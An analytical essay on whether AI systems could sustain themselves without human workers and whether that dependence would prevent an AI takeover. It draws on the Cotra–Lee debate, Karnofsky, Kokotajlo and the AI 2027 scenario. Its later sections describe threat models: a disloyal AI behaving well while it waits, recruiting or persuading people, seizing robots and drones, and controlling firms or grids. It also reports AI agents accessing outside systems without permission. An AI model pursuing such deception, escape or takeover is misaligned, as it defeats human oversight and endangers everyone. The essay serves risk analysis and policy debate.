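In *Import AI 467*, Clark reports on a prototype computer virus that spreads using AI models that it runs on the computers it infects. Every copy still depends on hardware and electricity that people supply.

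### The supply chain behind a chip

Without people, an AI population would run short of electricity first. Power stations often need fuel, and the grid has many parts that can break. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI means transformative AI) points out that people run the power stations and are essential to making the spare parts. Robots would have to do both and maintain the data centres too.

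The next problem would be replacing chips. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. AI systems could make the supply last longer by running some chips and storing the rest, or by making their software more efficient so that more copies fit on each chip. But they would eventually have to make new chips.

Cotra lists some of the steps: mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers, printing circuits on them with lithography machines, and constructing buildings and power sources for the finished chips. Each step has its own suppliers. An advanced lithography machine, for example, contains mirrors, lasers and pumps from specialised companies, which buy parts from other companies. The robots need motors, sensors, batteries and precision gears, so those supply chains would have to keep running too.

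A staged plan for a self-expanding industry on the moon shows how late chips might come if machines had to start from nothing. In Clark's summary, the first generation of machines makes water, gases, crude alloys and solar cells. Later generations add plastics, rubbers and more chemicals, and only the sixth makes all its electronics locally. Robots on Earth would have an easier start because people would have left them working factories and full warehouses.

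In the blog post *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that AI can't design its way around this dependence. The post cites the monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, the $20 billion to $40 billion cost of a fab and the tacit knowledge of the people who work there. These are good reasons to expect trouble with the newest chips, but a self-sufficient AI population wouldn't need them. Older chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing, but they can be made with simpler machines, which more than one company produces.

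AI systems might have all the necessary information and still fail at their first attempt to recreate their supply chain. AI Impacts argues that a system couldn't be confident of succeeding until it had tested every step, since even a robot with perfect hands would have to learn each skill. One commenter objects that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them. It leaves out partial solutions such as storing spare chips, though these would only give the AI more time to learn the skills.

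### Robots that replace themselves

Cotra thinks control limits robots more than their bodies do. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 2.5 per cent chance that AI would become self-sufficient by the end of 2026. In the main scenario where this happens, an AI system better than the top human experts would quickly work out how to run its supply chain with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots then in production, or with other existing machines.

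Lee accepts that AI systems might be clever enough within ten years, but doubts that they would have enough good robot bodies. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal minor injuries such as a cut finger. Lee compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine as energy-efficient as a bird that can also land on a branch. If human hands have a similar advantage, robots may need a technology nobody has invented yet.

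The robots would also have to last long enough to replace themselves. Suppose a robot does H hours of work before it is beyond repair, and making a new one takes h hours of work, including the work in every mine, factory and power station behind it. The robots can keep up their numbers only if

H > h.

If the whole price of a $30,000 robot went on labour at $30 an hour, the robot would take 1,000 hours of work to make. A robot as fast as a person would have to work continuously for about six weeks to replace itself, and one as fast as ZhaoFeng's factory robots would have to work for about 15 weeks. Many people in the supply chain earn much less than $30 an hour, so the true number of hours is probably higher. At $6 an hour, the two robots would have to work for about seven months and 17 months. They would have to work longer still to supply the AI systems with chips and power.

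By this measure, a robot doesn't need to be nearly as durable as a person. Lee's robot with the worn elbow motor could still pass, as long as replacing the motor took much less work than building a new robot. Lee concedes that an AI population needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, but he argues that it would need many more.

Factories can sustain a robot population equal to their yearly output multiplied by the number of years each robot lasts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year. That output would sustain about a million robots if each lasted two years.

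Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots became so useful that demand soared at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At the higher rate, production would eventually sustain 10 to 20 million robots with two-year lifetimes. These numbers are compatible with Cotra's ten years, but only if robots become useful enough to create that demand soon. At first, people would have to build and run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

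### The last 1 per cent

Having many robots would not be enough if each could do only a few jobs. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics, and she expects the automation of physical work to progress much as software did. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of material.

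Lee expects simpler robots to remain the better choice for most work. He thinks firms would automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand. If he is right, firms seeking profit could build a huge, highly automated industry that still needed people. A firm gains little by replacing the person who does the last 1 per cent, but an AI population without people couldn't keep running unless machines could do that work too.

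The remaining work is also spread across the world. Lee argues that if AI systems need ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. He makes the same point about logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces. The number of people needed therefore depends on the number of sites, even if there is little to do at each. Suppose there are 100,000 sites and each needs one person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 hours a week, each site needs just over four people, or about 420,000 across all sites.

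A small AI population could reduce this number by using only a few mines and factories. Remote control could reduce it further. If a robot fails because its software isn't good enough, a person on another continent can operate it. Someone has to be at the mine only if the robot's body can't do the job. The strength of Lee's argument therefore depends partly on whether he is right that robots are limited by their bodies.

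### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee both expect a weaker milestone first, at which AI systems run everything but still rely on some human workers, whom they direct. These workers would wear cameras and earpieces and wouldn't need to be experts. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

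Cotra thinks it plausible that only thousands of people would be needed. She imagines them working alongside millions of robots, doing only the odd jobs, like the person who moves things around in an almost fully automated factory. Lee thinks the scattered sites would require far more people, with guesses ranging from millions to hundreds of millions. For today's AI systems, Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee doesn't dispute it.

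Neither of them bases these numbers on a count, and Cotra says she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record what people and machines do at each step. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who suggested that maintaining modern technology in general takes between 100 million and a billion people. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a niche with 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, which requires teachers and some allowance for people who drop out.

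In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, John Q (2025) estimates that about 600 million people would be enough. He starts with a US population of 400 million (the true figure is nearer 340 million), then adds 100 million people abroad who make what Americans import and another 100 million whom those people employ. One commenter thinks 500,000 to a million people could sustain an advanced civilisation with the right automation.

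| Estimate | People needed | What they would sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Stross, in Marginal Revolution | 100 million to 1 billion | Today's level of technology |
| John Q | About 600 million | An economy like that of the United States |
| Cotra, for today | Tens of millions | The current AI population |
| Lee, for the future | Millions to hundreds of millions | An AI population with much better robots |
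| Cotra, for the future | Thousands | An AI population with millions of robots |

The estimates by Stross and John Q are probably too high for an AI population. They include children and retired people, as well as everyone who teaches, nurses or sells clothes. AI also changes Stross's calculation about training, because a company can copy a model that has learned a speciality. If half of John Q's 600 million people work, and a tenth of those workers do something AI systems depend on, AI would need 30 million workers. The tenth is only a guess, but the calculation shows that Cotra's figure for today is reasonable. Those workers would also need farmers and doctors, which would raise the number.

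### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee each name things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know why robots don't have better hands. If someone could build a great hand for $100 million, the problem may be cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one, the problem is more serious. She would also track how many humanoids companies make and how much work machines take over in chipmaking and power generation. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

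Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were still crude, because engineers could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra cares less about the type of robot and would count any machine that took over part of the supply chain.

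By these standards, the evidence from 2026 slightly favours Cotra. Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes suggests that robotics isn't stagnating, and makers shipped more than twice as many humanoids in nine months as Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025. But few of these robots do industrial work, and makers have published little about repairs, which are central to Lee's case.

Cotra also forecasts when AI production will reach parity, a later milestone than bare self-sufficiency. Her median date is mid-2032, as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reports in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Greenblatt's own median is late 2034 for a similar milestone that also requires AI to be as important as people in fighting a war. He warns that his view could easily change, because there has been little serious analysis of how fast automated industry could grow.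 He also thinks that if AI progress is slow, robots could transform industry before any AI system outperforms the best human experts at everything.

### Machines that grow

Cotra thinks AI systems far more intelligent than people might become self-sufficient through nanotechnology rather than robots, by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The AI systems would direct people and robots in the laboratory work. Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run on machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

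Living cells are the main reason to take this seriously, because they show that a self-reproducing system doesn't need a supply chain as long as a chip's. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals and turns them into all the parts of another bacterium, without a mine, a fab or a supplier of spare parts. It also repairs some of its own damage, which Lee says nobody knows how to do with ordinary manufacturing.

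Bacteria are much weaker evidence that anyone could design a useful machine of this kind soon. They evolved to survive and reproduce, whereas an AI population would also need its machines to compute, or to build things that can. In 2010, biologists got a bacterium to live with a genome they had synthesised, but they had to copy most of the genome from nature and put it into an existing cell. Designing something new would take a lot of trial and error, and even very intelligent systems would have to wait for the results.

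Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to sustain itself without people, but that this could plausibly take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can be confident that AI is very unlikely to do this by inventing radically new technology. They disagree about how much faster a system well beyond human intelligence could invent such technology, and nobody has yet observed such a system. People or robots would still have to do the experiments until the first of these new machines worked.

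## Whether dependence on people prevents a takeover

If AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, those people could in principle refuse to work for them. Many sceptics of AI takeover rely on some version of this idea.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reassuring argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can control the world without physical capacity, such as workers, weapons, factories and energy.
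2. An AI system that starts with nothing but software can't gain that capacity quickly.
3. People would notice a slow build-up.
4. People who noticed it would stop it.

If all four are true, an AI system can't take over while it depends on people. But the argument needs all four. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. That wouldn't make a takeover 59 per cent likely, since a takeover could fail for other reasons.

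Timothy B. Lee has made this argument in several places. In an early essay, which readers quote in the comments at Understanding AI, he accepts that intelligence would help an AI take over but points out that the AI would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. Few if any robots could repair an overhead power line or replace a failed server.

Lee's later essay in Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, also argues that computing power alone isn't enough to design rockets or weapons. More computing power improves chess programs because chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board. Designing rockets or weapons also takes knowledge that particular firms and armed forces have built up, and knowledge of other subjects, such as French literature, can't replace it. Lee therefore expects many AI systems with different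 strengths. He also doubts that armies and arms makers would share what they know with a rogue AI trying to build a robot army.

Lee gives his most concrete version of the argument in a reply to a reader, where he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory for killer robots in most rich countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers with the right skills would realise what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI chose an empty island instead, it would first have to build ports and airports, and governments would notice the deliveries. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't, but he expects any such project to be "noticed and stopped".

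Even a rich state with willing workers builds big weapons slowly. The US Navy laid the keel of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford in 2009 and took delivery in 2017.

### Ruling without manual work

Control requires physical capacity, but people who follow orders can supply it. Rulers seldom do physical work. In 1901 India had nearly 300 million people, and the senior civil service that ran most of it had only about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. These officials depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and farmers for almost everything, yet they ruled for decades because enough people kept obeying.

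Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could gain power. He supposes that a company trains an AI able to do any remote job. He estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach us only through the internet, and thinks we should worry about both.

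The number of copies comes from a forecast in which such a system arrives around 2036, and there would be fewer if it arrived earlier. But Karnofsky's main point doesn't depend on there being hundreds of millions of copies. One of Lee's readers notes that anyone can already earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit.

Sceptics can reply that hiring people isn't the same as commanding them. Governments can freeze bank accounts, and employees can quit when a job starts to look criminal. An AI that ruled through a human figurehead would depend on that person's loyalty. In his replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee adds that people are most easily persuaded by someone they trust, preferably face to face. An AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anybody in person, so he expects it to be at a huge disadvantage.

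### Persuading strangers

Some evidence about that disadvantage comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and prepared in advance. The AI models still shifted people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale.

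The models' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

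When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

These results count against Lee's claim that text puts an AI at a huge disadvantage, at least when both persuaders are strangers. They are only weak evidence that an AI could recruit loyal followers. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from breaking the law or obeying orders for months, and the participants had volunteered for paid studies. An AI could talk to the same person every day, but these experiments don't show whether repetition would make the effect last.

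### Robots that people build anyway

The claim that an AI can't gain physical capacity quickly is most convincing when the AI has to invent something new, such as the microscopic weapons in some takeover stories. Lee expects such weapons to take years of trial and error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made these stories well known, accepted that this was a challenge. Much like the commenter on *Contra EY*, he replied to Lee that a clever enough designer could choose structures that need little testing.

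If firms and governments built enough ordinary robots for an AI system to use, it would not need new inventions or factories of its own. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. He thinks they might also give these systems control of large numbers of vehicles, robots and weapons.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, describes how this could happen in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A company with superintelligent AI buys car factories, or partners with their owners, and converts them to make robots. These include mining and construction machines as well as humanoids, so that the company can build more factories. At first it pays millions of people to work under the AI's direction in special economic zones.

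Kokotajlo also led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, an arms race between the United States and China leads both to pursue full automation despite public objections, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. That date looks too early, since few humanoids were doing industrial work in 2026, but the objection to Lee still holds once people have built huge numbers of capable machines and put AI in charge of them, whenever that happens.

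Lee replies that no single AI would be in charge, because different firms would have systems built on their own knowledge. Kokotajlo expects much more concentration. If one to five companies lead the field, and each runs a million copies of its best one to three models, about ten minds would make almost all the decisions. Karnofsky adds that a balance of power between AI systems wouldn't protect people if the systems cooperated against them. Nobody knows whether they would, but a thousand firms renting the same few models would provide much less variety than Lee assumes.

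Lee largely accepts that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous. He tells one reader that people would then be in trouble if it turned against them, and that the right response is not to give AI control of weapons and key infrastructure. His argument that an AI can't gain physical capacity quickly therefore depends on people following this advice, and it gives no reason to expect that they will.

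His readers discuss what following it would involve. One suggests banning robots with human-like dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another would allow repair robots as long as an on-site operator controls them, with up to ten robots per operator. The first answers that inspectors can check a robot for dexterous hands much more easily than for a wireless connection. A third objects that such limits would give up a lot of productivity, and would rather people learned to build AI systems whose goals match ours.

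### A build-up that looks like growth

Officials would be alarmed to discover a secret robot army, but they might welcome an ordinary robot factory for the taxes and jobs. If the danger lies in who will eventually control the robots, inspecting the factory won't reveal it. In the later part of the *AI 2027* scenario, quoted in BMann Consulting's *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with each week that passes without dramatic treachery. Factories and solar panels spread across the prairies before the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

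Good behaviour is reassuring only if a disloyal system would probably have misbehaved by now. Suppose people start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a system is disloyal, and a disloyal system has a 5 per cent chance of revealing its disloyalty each year. After three years with no sign of disloyalty, the suspicion should fall only to 8.7 per cent. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, it should fall to 1.4 per cent. A system waiting for a good opportunity would be closer to the first case.

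Sceptics can answer that real AI systems make mistakes, and that investigators can look for evidence inside AI companies as well as around factories. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had accessed outside organisations' systems without permission, so some misbehaviour is discovered, though only afterwards.

People notice something wrong even in AI 2027. Researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find several signs that its best system is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so the company's leaders have grounds for suspicion but no proof. The more realistic worry about a slow build-up may be that people could watch all of it happen and still disagree about what it meant.

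### What people do once they suspect

In the scenario, a committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using the system. The worried researchers want to stop. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

The vote is fiction, and the scenario also has an ending in which the committee chooses to slow down. But the committee's reasoning is easy to reproduce. Let p be the chance that the system is disloyal, T the harm if it takes over, and R the harm from losing the race. If stopping means certain defeat and a disloyal system would certainly succeed, stopping is the better choice only when

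p > R/T.

Officials who think losing the race would be a fifth as bad as a takeover would continue until they were more than 20 per cent sure the system was disloyal. Several ambiguous warning signs might not make them that sure. If both countries stopped together, neither would lose the race, so stopping would do little harm compared with a takeover, and even a small suspicion would justify it.

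Kokotajlo thinks leaders in both countries would often want such a deal but wouldn't trust each other to keep it. Each would fear that the other was still improving its AI in a hidden data centre. He recommends research on ways to verify an agreement. Inspectors could fairly easily learn where most of the advanced chips are and whether they are switched on. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one, and harder still to do so without exposing state secrets.

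By the time anyone became suspicious of the system, hospitals, banks and power companies might themselves depend on it, and switching it off would disrupt all of them. Slow adoption would reduce that disruption. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses the suspect system for its research and its own computer security.

One of Lee's readers is more confident. He expects people to unite at the first sign of an AI manipulating politics, because they haven't faced an outside threat like it since sabre-toothed tigers. That is plausible after an open attack, but much less so when the evidence is ambiguous and the system is making its owners rich.

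### Extinction and control

In the debate with Lee, Cotra gives the risk of extinction as one reason to care about when AI becomes self-sufficient. An AI system that deliberately killed everyone would seem to need self-sufficient machines first, or it would soon stop running.

A system that doesn't aim to survive, or that wrongly judges its robots to be ready, could act before meeting this requirement. A small AI population could also gamble on learning to make new chips before its old ones wore out. Dependence on people makes deliberately causing human extinction a bad plan for an AI, but doesn't make it impossible.

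An AI doesn't need to be self-sufficient to control people. It could keep them alive because it needed their work, as the officials in India needed farmers. Suppose it needed 30 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions for today's AI. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so the AI would have enough even if 99% of them refused to cooperate.

A strike by specialists could work much better, because an AI can't quickly replace technicians who know a particular chip factory or stretch of power line, especially if nobody has written down what they know. As AI gets better at directing human workers, specialists will lose some of this leverage, because a beginner taking instructions through an earpiece can do more of their work. Cotra says that once AI depends on only thousands of people, a few who were coerced or willing to help could make a real difference to a takeover.

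### A later date or a slower takeover

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes a shortage of computing power, which slows the improvement of AI itself, from regulations and the time needed to build factories, which slow automation. If both kinds of bottleneck are strong, AI and the economy take a long time to speed each other up.

Bottlenecks can delay the date when a takeover becomes possible without making the takeover itself slower. In an invented example, an AI needs 10 million robots to take control, and the world starts with 100,000. Slow manufacturing would delay the point at which there are enough robots, but the AI would already be operating them and could still seize them in a week.

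| | Robots double every year | Robots double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Time until there are 10 million robots | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Length of the takeover, if people build the robots and let the AI operate them | 1 week | 1 week |
| Length of the takeover, if the AI openly builds the robots itself | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

Lee's reply about permits and suspicious workers fits the last row, where people would have years to respond to a known enemy. Karnofsky's scenario fits the row above. He compares the scenario to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

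The extra years before the takeover are still valuable. Researchers could use them to learn to tell loyal systems from disloyal ones, and governments could agree on inspections. An AI that expected to wait 13 years might also prefer to bargain, since its makers would probably replace it with a newer model long before then. But the delay protects people only if they use it, and a long period without trouble may make them less inclined to prepare.

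Some barriers would also lengthen the takeover. If robots came from many makers, ran on different software and needed someone on site to start them, an AI would have to gain control of them one group at a time. That would give people time to react to the first losses.

### A firm, a power grid and an army

An AI system could run a company without robots, because the company can hire people to do its physical work. Warehouse workers already pick goods in the order a computer sets. The barriers are mostly legal. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one. These rules do little to limit the system's control if the directors approve whatever it recommends.

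Courts and banks are a stronger barrier, since they can freeze the company's money or close it down. Employees are another barrier. Lee expects that if a stranger started asking employees oddly specific questions, their firm would soon tell them to stop talking. People can therefore take power back from an AI in charge of one firm, as long as the courts and police don't depend on the same AI.

Causing a blackout is much easier than keeping a power grid running. In December 2015, hackers remotely cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. An AI would depend heavily on people's physical work and local knowledge to keep a grid running, because storms bring down lines and worn parts need replacing. Its own data centres would also need the grid, so a long blackout would harm the AI too, unless it had separate power stations.

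The Ukrainian crews could respond as they did because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A power company that removed the controls to save money, or let its experienced staff go, would lose that protection. Better robots would eventually weaken the physical barrier as well, because an AI that could repair the lines itself would no longer need the crews.

Dependence on soldiers has traditionally limited military commanders, because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated weapons that obeyed an AI system would remove this barrier. Drones don't have to grip anything, so this would not require any advance in robot hands.

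An army would still need people for fuel, ammunition and repairs, but it can fight for days or weeks on stored supplies. If it won in that time, it could force people to resupply it. The most important barrier is therefore the requirement that a person approve before weapons fire. One of Lee's readers proposes that only an officer should be able to control a military robot. Armed forces can adopt that rule at any time, but they will be under pressure to drop it if a rival's weapons react faster without an officer in control.
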